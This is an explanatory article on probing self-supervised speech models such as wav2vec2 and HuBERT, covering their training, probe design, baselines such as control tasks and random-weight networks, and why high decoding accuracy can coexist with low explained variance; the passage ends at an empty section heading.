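# Decoding accuracy and explained variance as measures of linguistic structure in speech models

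## What does it mean to decode linguistic structure from a speech model?

A speech model is a neural network that turns a sound recording into a series of vectors, lists of numbers that other software can use to produce a transcript or identify the speaker. Many of these networks train only on recordings, without transcripts or labels marking where a vowel, word or sentence begins. Yet a simple classifier can often use the vectors from the middle of such a network to identify the sound the speaker was making at a given moment. Researchers call this procedure probing, and call a property decodable if the classifier recovers it.

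Most probing work on speech uses two model families, wav2vec2 and HuBERT. Wav2vec2 dates from 2020, which is old for this field, but its training method is still in use. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) scaled it up to 7 billion parameters for a speech recogniser that covers more than 1,600 languages. Probing studies tend to use the small original, wav2vec2-base, which has 95 million parameters. Anyone can download it and compare their findings with years of earlier results.

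### From a waveform to vectors

At 16,000 samples per second, a computer stores a two-second recording of someone saying "the dog slept by the door" as 32,000 numbers, each a measurement of the sound wave at one instant. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced wav2vec2, a model that first passes this waveform through seven convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a short window along its input and computes the same weighted sums at every position. The window moves 5 steps at a time in the first layer and 2 at a time in the other six. Since 5 × 2⁶ = 320, the last layer outputs one vector for every 320 samples, or 20 milliseconds. Each vector depends on 400 samples (25 milliseconds), so the inputs to neighbouring vectors overlap a little. The example sentence yields 99 vectors. The unit of time corresponding to one vector is called a frame.

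Up to this point, each frame's vector contains information from only 25 milliseconds of sound. The network then converts each vector from 512 numbers to 768 and sends them all through twelve transformer layers. Each layer updates every frame's vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the frames in the recording, an operation called self-attention, and again outputs 768 numbers per frame. Probing studies call the 768 numbers for one frame at one layer the representation. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) labels the input to the first transformer layer as layer 0. Including layer 0, the example sentence has thirteen sets of 99 vectors, or close to a million numbers.

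Because of self-attention, the layer 9 vector for a 20-millisecond frame inside the word "door" may carry information about the preceding words, the grammar of the sentence or the speaker's voice. This is why it makes sense to look for syntax in the vector for a single frame.

### Training without transcripts

In self-supervised training the recording itself supplies the right answers. The procedure for wav2vec2 hides parts of the input and trains the network to identify what belongs there. Baevski and colleagues pick 6.5% of the frames at random as starting points and mask ten frames from each. The masks overlap, cover about 49% of all frames and last 299 milliseconds on average, long enough to swallow several speech sounds. At each masked frame the network outputs a vector c, and the training procedure compares c with 101 candidates: a simplified code q for the sound that was really there,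 and 100 distractors from other masked frames of the same recording. The codes come from a learned inventory of discrete units. The quantity to minimise is

loss = −log [ exp(sim(c, q)/κ) / Σ exp(sim(c, q′)/κ) ],

where sim is the cosine similarity between two vectors, κ is a constant (0.1) and the sum runs over all 101 candidates q′. The loss is small when c lies close to the right code and far from the distractors, and for this reason the task is known as contrastive. Since the distractors come from the same recording, and so usually from the same voice, recognising the voice does not by itself pick out the right candidate.

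HuBERT has the same architecture but different training targets. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) first sorted all frames of the training audio into 100 clusters by their acoustic features, without regard to language. They then trained the network to predict the cluster label of each masked frame. Next, they sorted the frames into 500 clusters using the first network's layer-6 representations, and trained a new network on those labels.

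Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, point out that the two models' losses have the same form, except that the candidates in HuBERT are all the cluster labels, while those in wav2vec 2.0 are the right code and a sample of wrong ones. Training HuBERT on the contrastive task had little effect on how strongly each layer correlated with phoneme, word and speaker identity. The second round of clustering had a large effect, raising the final layers' correlation with phonemes and words and lowering their correlation with speakers. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, found a similar effect using probes. After 250,000 training updates in each round, phoneme identity was most decodable at layer 5 of the first-round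 HuBERT and at layer 9 of the second-round one. The layer where a structure is easiest to decode therefore depends on the training targets as well as the audio.

A network that has finished this stage is a base model. Engineers can train it further on labeled data for a particular task. For speech recognition, Baevski and colleagues add a layer on top that outputs letters. They train with a loss called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which rewards the correct string of letters however the network spreads it over the frames. They keep the convolutional layers fixed and update the transformer layers. The result is an ASR-tuned (automatic speech recognition) model. Shen and colleagues also made a SID-tuned model by training wav2vec2-base to identify speakers on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks read by volunteers. The three versions are useful to compare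 because they share an architecture and a starting point but differ in what the last stage of training rewarded.

### Sounds, words, syntax and voices

The properties that researchers try to decode range from the physical signal to grammar. The lowest level consists of acoustic measurements such as pitch, loudness and the distribution of energy over frequencies. The next level is phones, which are single speech sounds, such as the three in "dog". Phones make up words, and words have syntactic properties. In "the dog slept", for example, "dog" is a noun and the subject of "slept". *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes this hierarchy in terms of timescale and abstraction. Pitch is present in the sound wave at any instant, whereas being the subject of a verb is a relation between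 words that may be a second apart, and it has no fixed sound.

Many earlier studies reportedly found that local acoustics and voice characteristics are clearest in the early layers, and phone and word identity in the middle to late ones. Tanibata and colleagues' results for wav2vec2 fit this pattern. Absolute pitch was easiest to decode at layer 1 and was decodable almost from the start of training. Phoneme identity was barely decodable after 100 training updates, and by the end of training it was easiest to decode at layer 8.

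Speaker identity is the main point of comparison in this literature. It is not a linguistic property, since anybody can say "the dog slept by the door". A recogniser has to produce the same transcript for different voices, so one might expect a model of language to discard the voice, whereas an identification system has to preserve it. Speaker labels also matter in practice, because a model that stores who is talking raises privacy questions.

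### Attaching labels to frames

A probe needs a label for each frame, but a transcript gives only the words in order, without times. Phoneticians can mark the boundaries by hand, as they did for TIMIT, a corpus of 630 American speakers reading sentences. Tanibata and colleagues used those labels for their phoneme probes. For larger collections, researchers use forced alignment. The software looks up each word of the transcript in a pronunciation dictionary to get a sequence of phones. It then uses an acoustic model, a statistical description of how each phone sounds, to find the division of the recording that best fits this sequence. *Tradition or Innovation* (2024) explains that the alignment is "forced" because the sequence is fixed. An aligner receives the words and only places them in time, while a recogniser has to work out which words are in the audio.

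Suppose the aligner puts "dog" between 0.20 and 0.50 seconds. All fifteen frames get the word label "dog" and the syntactic label "noun". The phone label changes every few frames within the word, while the speaker label stays the same for all 99 frames of the sentence. Shen and colleagues attached their word and syntax labels this way, using an aligner called WebMAUS, but took their phonetic information from a separate neural network that estimates the probability of each phone at each moment.

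Alignment errors are small, but phones are short enough for them to matter. *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026* (McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues, 2026) compares several aligners with hand-corrected boundaries. The Montreal Forced Aligner, the most widely used of them, misplaced phone boundaries by an average of 12.1 milliseconds in TIMIT and 13.9 in Buckeye, a corpus of spontaneous speech. MAUS, the system behind WebMAUS, misplaced them by 11.3 and 18.4. The TIMIT set in that study has 216,284 phones in 5.38 hours, or about 90 milliseconds per phone with pauses included, which is four or five frames. An error of half a frame or more at either end can easily give one of those frames the wrong label, so some of a probe's apparent mistakes will be mistakes in the labels. Telephone conversation is even harder to align. In *Where Words Begin and End* (2026),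 the Montreal aligner's average error for word boundaries grew to 36.5 milliseconds on recordings from real landlines.

Some researchers reduce the effect of boundary errors by averaging over frames. Huo and Dunbar, for example, average the middle third of each phone. Pasad, Chien and colleagues (2023) found in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* that the information that identifies a word is concentrated near its centre, which is another reason to avoid the edges of words. Shen and colleagues probe single frames, which stays closer to what the model computes but leaves boundary errors in.

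### Fitting and scoring a probe

The decoding probe is a simple statistical model trained on labelled data. Shen and colleagues randomly drew up to 15 frames from each utterance and dropped the silent ones, which left about 230,000 pairs of a representation and its labels. They set aside a fifth of the data for testing and fitted a separate linear classifier for each layer on the rest. Training changes only the probe's weights, and the speech model stays frozen.

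A linear probe for phones has 768 weights and one constant for each phone. To classify a frame, it multiplies the 768 numbers of the representation by the weights for "d" and adds up the products and the constant. It does the same for every other phone and picks the one with the highest total. With the 38 phoneme classes that Tanibata and colleagues use, the probe has 29,222 adjustable numbers. That is enough that it could fit chance patterns in the training frames, so only the score on held-out frames counts. Shen and colleagues also use ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights. They choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which uses repeated trial splits within the training data.

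How to split the data into training and test sets depends on the property being decoded. A probe for speaker identity needs every speaker in both sets, because a classifier cannot identify a speaker who was absent from its training data. For pitch relative to a speaker's own range, Tanibata and colleagues instead reserved 6 of 20 speakers for testing, so that the probe could not memorise each person's range.

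The simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-out frames that the probe labels correctly. It can be misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the others. If 70 of 100 test frames have the label "a", 20 "s" and 10 "t", a rule that always answers "a" has an accuracy of 70%, which is called the majority baseline. A probe that gets 63 of the "a" frames, 10 of the "s" frames and 2 of the "t" frames right has an accuracy of 75%, only 5 points higher. Balanced accuracy, which scikit-learn's *balanced_accuracy_score* defines as the average of the success rates for each class, separates the two more clearly. The probe scores (90% + 50% + 20%) / 3 = 53%, and the rule scores 33%. In wav2vec2-base, Shen and colleagues' phone probe reached its best balanced accuracy, 70.3%, at layer 9, where its plain accuracy was 76.4%. The gap suggests that the probe did worse on the rarer phones.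 For speakers, the majority baseline was only about 0.4%, because no speaker supplied more than a small share of the data.

Pitch has no classes, so accuracy does not apply, and researchers use explained variance instead. Variance is the average squared distance of a set of values from their mean. Take four frames with pitches of 100, 120, 140 and 160 hertz. The mean is 130, and the squared distances from it (900, 100, 100 and 900) sum to 2,000, which makes a variance of 500. If a probe predicts 110, 120, 140 and 150, its squared errors sum to 200. Then

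R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean) = 1 − 200/2,000 = 0.9,

and the probe explains 90% of the variance. As the documentation of scikit-learn's *r2_score* notes, perfect predictions give 1, always predicting the mean gives 0, and worse predictions give negative values. Had the probe predicted the four pitches in reverse order, R² would be −3. Tanibata and colleagues' pitch probe reached 0.92 at layer 1 of wav2vec2 and between 0.68 and 0.77 in the middle layers.

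### Two different questions

At layer 12 of wav2vec2-base, Shen and colleagues' speaker probe reached 94.5% balanced accuracy, while their phone probe's best was 70.3%. They caution that this gap does not definitively show that the voice takes up more of the model's representations than the sounds of speech do. The tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes, and neither score measures a share of the representation. A linear probe may put nearly all its weight on a few directions in the 768-dimensional space, and its accuracy will be the same however large the part it ignores.

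R² can measure such a share if the regression predicts the representation's 768 numbers from known properties. This kind of regression is called an encoding probe. Suppose that speaker identity predicted a layer's representations with an R² of 0.05. It would leave 95% of the variance unexplained, even if a decoding probe identified the speaker correctly every time. High decoding accuracy for a property therefore doesn't show how much of the representation that property accounts for.

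## What does above-chance accuracy establish?

Suppose a linear probe on one layer of a speech model labels 65% of held-out frames with the correct phone, where always guessing the most common phone would score 12%. This shows that a linear classifier, fitted to this many labelled frames, can extract phone labels from that layer for new frames of the same kind of speech. The score alone does not show that the model learned about phones during training, that phones are a prominent part of its representations, or that the model uses them to do its task, though researchers often want to draw these conclusions.

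Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed how researchers had used probes to study models of language and the problems with their reasoning. A score means little without a comparison, and it depends on the type of classifier as well as the representation. The score shows a correlation, so the model may not use the property that the probe finds. It also comes from one dataset, which represents the general task imperfectly. Researchers can only find properties that they thought to look for and had labels for. Belinkov also notes that researchers took good scores as evidence of a representation's "quality", "readability" or "usability", often without defining the terms.

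Even the claim that a layer "contains information" about phones needs care, because every layer is computed from the recording and therefore cannot contain more information about the phones than the recording does. In symbols, I(phone; layer) ≤ I(phone; recording), where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Anyone who understands the language can hear the phones in the recording, so the information was there before the network processed it. The network can change how easily a simple classifier extracts that information. To find out how much of a score is due to the network's training, researchers have to compare that score with scores obtained in other ways.

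### Guessing the most common label

A probe that beats the majority baseline has learned more than how frequent the labels are. For phones, this baseline is easy to beat. In the data of *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026), the most common phoneme accounts for only 11.6% of the labels. Shen and colleagues found that their phone and speaker probes beat the majority baseline at every layer of the base, ASR-tuned and SID-tuned models, so this comparison does not distinguish the three models.

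Showing that above-chance accuracy is statistically significant adds little. The test set holds about 46,000 frames, and if these were independent, an accuracy of 10% would have a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. An accuracy one point above chance would then be highly significant. Frames from the same utterance are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger, but with this much data a probe can still perform significantly better than chance while misclassifying nearly all frames.

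A guess can also use more information than label frequencies. For three-phoneme words, *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* reports that always guessing the most common word of that length is right 14.9% of the time, while guessing the most common word for a given sequence of three phonemes is right 50.3% of the time. A word probe with 40% accuracy would therefore be well above the majority baseline but less accurate than guessing from three phonemes and word frequencies.

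### Random labels

If a representation preserves everything in its input, a flexible enough probe with enough labelled data can learn any task from it. A high score may then be the probe's own work. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They studied ELMo, a network from 2018 that turns each word of a written sentence into a vector, and trained probes to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary. If "dog" happened to draw the tag for a past-tense verb, it kept that tag in every sentence. Grammar is no help here, and a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Held-out accuracy can still be high, because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. The measure of interest is

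selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe's slightly higher accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could memorise arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was the usual way to constrain probes, did not help.

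The two probes also made different mistakes. The larger one often tagged the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it made the distinction itself by combining two separate hints, a plural ending and a name.

Selectivity changed the comparison between layers as well. These are the linear probe's scores, in percent and percentage points:

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
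|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on layer 2 is hardly more accurate than one on a network that has learned nothing about context. But the random tags are hardest to learn from layer 2, which suggests that a word's identity is harder to recover there. The probe has to get its 96.6% accuracy from something other than the word's identity, probably its part of speech.

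*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probe scores. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these tasks are unlike language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. The best strategy is therefore pure memorisation. The paper instead proposes comparing the information in a representation before and after applying a function that discards some of it. According to Belinkov, later work found the two criteria almost equivalent, both in theory and in practice.

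A more damaging objection is that success on random labels need not come from the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. It would rank last among the paper's probes on selectivity, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The random tags depend on the word's identity, which the representation contains. Accuracy on a control task therefore reflects both the representation and the probe, as the ELMo table also suggests.

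This kind of control is hard to apply to phones. If every "d" becomes an "s" and every "s" a "k", a probe learns the new labels exactly as easily as the old ones. Giving each frame its own random label leaves no pattern that generalises to held-out frames, so every probe falls to chance. A useful control needs recurring units that a probe could memorise, such as words. Belinkov sees a similar difficulty with properties of whole sentences.

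Speech researchers more often limit the probe's capacity directly. Tanibata and colleagues used a probe with a hidden layer of 256 units for their main phoneme results, then repeated the task without the hidden layer. The same layers performed best with this linear probe, so the shift to a later layer in HuBERT's second round does not depend on a flexible probe.

### Untrained networks

Whether training put a structure into the representations is a separate question from how flexible the probe is. The direct test is to run the same probe on a network with the same architecture and random weights. Such a network still transforms the recording in a fixed way, and similar sounds tend to produce similar vectors. Its hundreds of random combinations of the input also give a linear probe many features to use. Engineers have built speech recognisers this way, by training only a simple output stage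 on top of a random network.

Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) made this comparison for speech in *Analyzing analytical methods*. The earlier phoneme-decoding studies they reviewed had left it out. They used a transformer that transcribed LibriSpeech and two recurrent networks, which process a recording step by step and carry a memory forward. One recurrent network learned to match photographs with spoken captions, and the other learned to transcribe the same captions.

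They probed each model in two ways. A local probe predicted the phoneme from the vector at a single time step. A pooled probe took one vector for the whole utterance, for example the average over time, and predicted which phonemes occurred anywhere in it. The score was the relative error reduction,

RER = (error of the majority guess − error of the probe) / error of the majority guess.

With a majority guess that is wrong 88.4% of the time and a probe that is wrong 30% of the time, this gives 0.66.

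In the transformer, training made a large difference to the scores of both kinds of probe. In the recurrent network that matched captions with photographs, the local probe scored almost as well with random weights as with trained ones at every layer, while the pooled probe's scores differed clearly between the two from the first recurrent layer onwards. The recurrent recogniser showed the same pattern. Chrupała and colleagues write that if they had used only the local probe, they would have concluded that learning had only a weak effect on how recurrent models encode phonology.

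Their explanation is that the architectures mix information over time differently. Each step of a recurrent layer combines the current input with the layer's previous state. Even with random weights, this gives the probe recombined features and some local context, which both help identify a phoneme. A transformer layer mixes all the time steps at once, and with random weights this mostly scrambles them. Averaging a random recurrent network's vectors over an utterance gives a vector close to zero, which is why the pooled probe found so little there. Each study therefore needs a random-weight baseline from the same architecture as its trained model, probed in the same way.

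In *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023) did this for HuBERT, with a finer distinction. English speakers release a puff of air (aspiration) after the "p" in "peak" but not after the "p" in "speak", so the second "p" sounds more like the "b" in "beak". A phonetic probe had to separate the aspirated "p" of "peak" from the other two sounds. A phonemic probe had to group the two kinds of "p" together against "b", as English spelling does. Since a probe could do this by detecting the "s" in "speak", the researchers added a third class of sounds that also follow an "s" and required the probe to distinguish these too.

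One speaker recorded 26,793 words and 9,592 invented words. Performance was measured by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Trained HuBERT scored nearly 1.0 on both tasks. Random HuBERT scored much lower in its transformer layers but still beat chance, which Martin and colleagues attribute to randomly projecting the sound into a high-dimensional space.

They then reduced the representations of the speech-trained and random models to 16 dimensions each. To help choose that number, they used easy tasks that a phonological representation should pass (classifying a phoneme as a consonant or a vowel) and tasks it should fail (doing the same for a phoneme several positions away). The scores were no longer near the ceiling, and HuBERT trained on speech beat the random version on both the phonemic and the phonetic task. Some confounds probably remain. The random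 model was unexpectedly better at the phonemic task than at the phonetic one, perhaps because this speaker pronounced the "p" of "speak" and the "b" of "beak" differently.

How much training adds also depends on the property. In Tanibata and colleagues' experiments, a probe for the boundaries between phones had an F1 score of 0.65 to 0.68 after 100 training updates and 0.76 to 0.79 at the end. (F1 combines the share of detected boundaries that are real with the share of real boundaries that the probe detects.) For phoneme identity, the score rose from about 0.18 to 0.76 in HuBERT and 0.83 in wav2vec2. A boundary is often an abrupt change in the sound, which a network can preserve with very little training.

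### Networks trained on other sounds

A network might learn to represent abrupt changes, pitch or rhythm from any kind of audio. Beating an untrained network shows that training helped, but not whether the training had to be on speech. Martin and colleagues also tested a HuBERT trained on AudioSet recordings without speech. This model did nearly as well as the speech-trained one on the aspiration tasks with the full representation, and fell behind only after the reduction in dimensions.

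de Heer Kloots and colleagues used this kind of baseline throughout their study. They trained six models on 831 hours of Dutch conversations, interviews, news and read speech: two each of wav2vec2, first-round HuBERT and second-round HuBERT, starting from different random weights. The baseline was a wav2vec2 model that had trained on 900 hours of environmental sound. The test recordings were audiobooks read by one man, so that differences between voices could not affect the results. The researchers looked for nine structures, using measures they considered more sensitive than classification accuracy to small changes during training:

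| Structures | Score | Value if the structure is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Phones, syllables, syllable types, word forms, parts of speech | Silhouette score: how tightly items with the same label cluster, after a projection fitted to separate the labels (−1 to 1) | 0 |
| Acoustics, word meaning | Correlation between distances in the model and distances in a reference space | 0 |
| Words that sound alike | Share of cases where two tokens of one word are closer than tokens of two different words | 0.5 |
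| Syntactic dependencies | Share of links between words that a fitted projection recovers | No fixed value |

After 100,000 training steps, the Dutch models generally scored higher than the baseline on all nine. The researchers also show how the scores of one of the wav2vec2 models changed during training. Its acoustic score rose steeply and levelled off within about 10,000 steps, around when most of its linguistic scores overtook the baseline's. Its score for parts of speech took until about 25,000 steps to do so, and its score for syntactic dependencies until about 50,000. Until then, the baseline, which had never trained on speech, did as well or better on syntax, so the Dutch model's syntax score was not evidence that it had learned any Dutch grammar.

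A model of environmental sound can recover some syntactic links because many of them join neighbouring words, which are close in time. De Heer Kloots and colleagues compared the recovered links with a chain connecting each word to the next. The environmental sound model's links matched this chain better than the true sentence structure, whereas the speech-trained models' links eventually matched the true structure better.

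Layer 6 of first-round HuBERT did not beat the baseline on parts of speech or dependencies even after 100,000 training steps. Second-round HuBERT was trained on clusters from that layer, but its best scores were higher than the first round's on every structure except acoustics. A structure can therefore be weak or undetectable in the training targets and still emerge in the model trained on them. Most scores had stopped improving by 100,000 steps, and when the researchers continued training to 200,000, only the dependency score rose consistently.

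Comparison with this baseline can show an effect of training on speech rather than other sounds, but not an effect specific to Dutch. A model trained on German, for example, might also have beaten the baseline, but de Heer Kloots and colleagues did not test one. They also used the same wav2vec2 baseline for both kinds of HuBERT, so the models in those comparisons differ in training method as well as audio.

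### Decoding a property and using it

These comparisons all concern how a structure got into the representations, but a model can acquire a structure without using it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property. The property was therefore no help with the task, but probes could still decode it afterwards.

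In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) accurately decoded the speaker's sex from three speech recognisers, which have no obvious need for that information. In one of them, a large wav2vec2 model, they added a fixed vector to an early layer for every male speaker, to make the representations resemble those of female speakers. The share of these representations that a probe on the next layer classified as female rose from 8.09% to 99.87%, while the word error rate barely changed, from 36.760% to 36.879%. A probe's classifications can therefore change almost completely with almost no effect on the accuracy of the transcripts. This does not prove that the recogniser ignores the speaker's sex, because the later layers largely undid the change.

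### Why scores for different properties share no scale

Finally, above-chance scores do not establish which of two properties is more prominent. For Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, Bourrel and colleagues report best macro-F1 scores (F1 averaged over the classes) of 0.941 for sex, 0.696 for accent and 0.397 for age. Sex has two classes here and the others have five, so random guessing would score 0.500 for sex, 0.190 for accent and 0.199 for age. Correcting for this with (score − chance) / (1 − chance) gives 0.88, 0.62 and 0.25.

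The corrected scores still depend on how hard each task is. The age classes are decades, so speakers aged 29 and 30 are in different classes even though their voices may not differ. No probe could score 1 on such labels, however much of the representation was about age. Some researchers estimate a ceiling from human performance or from a separate model trained for the task, but a score relative to a ceiling still measures how well a probe predicts labels.

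The choice of probe also affects accuracy, and it affects some models more than others. *S-JEPA* (2026) compares a new speech model of the same name with an older one, WavLM. WavLM was more accurate on phonemes with a linear probe (86.1% to 82.8%), but S-JEPA was more accurate when the probe was a small neural network (88.0% to 87.5%). The ranking of two models on the same labels can therefore depend on the probe, and a ranking of two different properties is even less secure.

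Wav2vec2's higher score for speakers than for phones could come from differences in the number of classes, in how evenly the labels are spread or in how reliable the labels are. A speaker probe may also use cues from the microphone or the room. In *S-JEPA*, linear probes on LibriSpeech identified which audiobook chapter a recording came from with 93.2% accuracy for S-JEPA and 88.2% for HuBERT, even though one person often reads many chapters of a book.

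## How can a structure be easy to decode and still explain little variance?

A probe can identify a property correctly in 99.9% of frames even if the property accounts for less than a thousandth of the variance in the representation. Shen and colleagues found a similar gap between decoding accuracy and explained variance in wav2vec2. The examples below show how such a gap can arise, using two imaginary phones and invented numbers.

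Suppose that half of the frames are "d" and the other half "t". The vector δ runs between two points in the 768-dimensional space, the average of all the "d" representations and the average of all the "t" representations. Individual frames scatter around the average for their phone because speakers, neighbouring sounds and recording conditions differ. Statisticians call this scatter noise, though much of it may be structure of another kind. Assume that the noise has a normal (Gaussian) distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ for both phones. This 768-by-768 matrix has the variance of each dimension on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of dimensions elsewhere.

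### The two formulas

A linear probe with weights w places each frame on a line by taking a weighted sum. The averages of the two phones are wᵀδ apart on that line (the sum of each weight times the matching entry of δ), and the frames of each phone scatter around their average with a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw). The best cut-off is halfway between the averages. The probe then labels a frame correctly unless noise moves it more than half the gap towards the other average, so its accuracy is Φ(½ wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣw)), where Φ(z) is the normal cumulative distribution, the probability that a normal variable is less than z standard deviations above its mean.

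The best weights are w = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, as Fang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions*, set out. With these weights the gap becomes δᵀΣ⁻¹δ and the standard deviation becomes the square root of the same quantity. Dividing one by the other gives

accuracy = Φ(½√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)).

The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart the two averages are in standard deviations of the noise.

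Now reverse the direction. An encoding probe that knows only the phone does best if it predicts the average representation for that phone. Each average lies half of δ away from the overall mean, so the variance due to the phone is ¼‖δ‖², where ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of δ. The probe cannot predict the scatter around the averages. The total variance of that scatter is the trace of Σ, the sum of its diagonal. Therefore

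share of variance = ¼‖δ‖² / (¼‖δ‖² + trace Σ).

When the noise in each dimension is independent of the noise in the others, δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is a sum with one term per dimension, the squared difference divided by the noise variance in that dimension. A dimension where the phones do not differ adds zero, however noisy it is, and the probe can ignore it without losing accuracy. The share instead adds up the noise of all 768 dimensions before dividing, so noise in any dimension lowers it. Rescaling a dimension can also change the share, but not the best linear accuracy.

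The same contrast exists without normal distributions. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes two measures of how a neural response relates to a feature of the world. Sensitivity is the mutual information between the response and the feature divided by the total uncertainty about the feature. Specificity is the same mutual information divided by the total variability of the response. Neuroscientists usually estimate sensitivity with decoding models and specificity with encoding models. Suppose a response consists of 100 independent coin flips, one of which gives the feature. The response and the feature share one bit of information. That is all of the feature's information, so sensitivity is 100%, but only one of the response's 100 bits, so specificity is 1%.

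### A small difference in a quiet direction

In the first example, the averages of "d" and "t" differ in only one dimension, where they are 0.6 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 767 dimensions contain only noise, which is independent of the noise in the first. The total noise variance across all 768 dimensions is 100. The averages are 0.6/0.1 = 6 standard deviations apart, so decoding accuracy is Φ(3) = 99.9%. The variance due to the phone is ¼ × 0.6² = 0.09, which is 0.09/100.09, or 0.09%, of the total variance.

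If the noise in the other dimensions grew until the total variance was 200, the share would halve and accuracy would stay the same. If instead the difference between the phones doubled to 1.2, the share would roughly quadruple, to 0.36%, but accuracy could hardly change because it was already close to 100%.

Allefeld and Haynes (2014), in *Searchlight-based multi-voxel pattern analysis of fMRI by cross-validated MANOVA*, proposed replacing accuracy in brain imaging, partly because accuracy levels off in this way. For two equally common classes, their measure is a quarter of the squared Mahalanobis distance, which they describe as explained variance in units of the noise variance. It is 9 in this example and would be 36 with the doubled difference. It is not a share of the total variance, so it would still be 9 if the noise in the other 767 dimensions were a thousand times larger.

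Trained speech models seem to encode phones and speakers in nearly perpendicular directions, which helps phones to be easy to decode while explaining little variance. In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied six models, including wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. They averaged the frames of each of 39 phones and each of 40 speakers, then found the directions in which the phone averages differ and those in which the speaker averages differ. The two sets of directions were close to perpendicular in all six models. A change of voice can therefore move a frame a long way without moving it towards another phone. This movement lowers the phones' share of the variance but does little harm to a phone probe's accuracy, because the probe does not need those directions. Within each model, phone accuracy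 tended to be higher in layers where the two sets were closer to perpendicular. The rank correlations were 0.54 to 0.78 in the five transformer models, though layers differ in other ways too.

### A weak difference in every direction

A structure can also be easy to decode even if every direction is noisy. In the second example, the averages differ by 0.2 in each of the 768 dimensions, and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 1. A probe that uses only one dimension is right Φ(0.1) = 54% of the time. If a probe adds up all 768, the gap between the averages grows to 768 × 0.2 = 153.6. Independent noise partly cancels in a sum, so its standard deviation grows only to √768 = 27.7. The averages of the sums are therefore 5.54 standard deviations apart, and the accuracy is Φ(2.77) = 99.7%.

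The variance due to the phone is ¼ × 768 × 0.2² = 7.68 and the noise variance is 768, which makes a share of 1%. Changing the number of dimensions does not affect this share, because each new dimension adds signal and noise in the same proportion. The accuracy does change:

| Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 84.1% | 1% |
| 768 | 99.7% | 1% |

A wider model could therefore have higher probe accuracy than a narrow one even if the phone explained the same share of the variance in both. This depends on the noise being independent across dimensions. If the same disturbance moved all 768 dimensions together, adding them up would not reduce it, and accuracy would stay at 54%.

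### A large share with modest accuracy

A property can also explain much of the variance but be harder to decode, when it causes large differences but its classes overlap. Suppose the class averages are 2 apart in one dimension, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the noise variance in all other dimensions totals 0.5. The decoding accuracy is Φ(1) = 84.1%, well below that in both earlier examples. The share of variance explained is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 40%, more than 400 times as large as in the quiet direction.

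With two equally common classes, a very large share of explained variance rules out poor accuracy. The noise in the useful direction is at most the total noise, so a share s guarantees that the best linear accuracy is at least Φ(√(s/(1 − s))). This minimum is 84.1% for a share of 50% and 99.9% for a share of 90%. The reverse does not hold, since an accuracy of 99.9% is compatible with any share from just above zero up to 90%.

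With more classes, the accuracy can be much lower. Suppose an analyst sorts frames into ten equally common levels of loudness. The average representations of neighbouring levels lie one unit apart along a line, and the noise along that line has a standard deviation of 1. The best probe is right only 44% of the time, mostly because it confuses neighbouring levels. The variance between the ten averages is 8.25. If the noise in all other directions has a combined variance of 7.25, loudness accounts for 8.25/(8.25 + 1 + 7.25), or half of the total variance.

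### Decoder weights and noise cancellation

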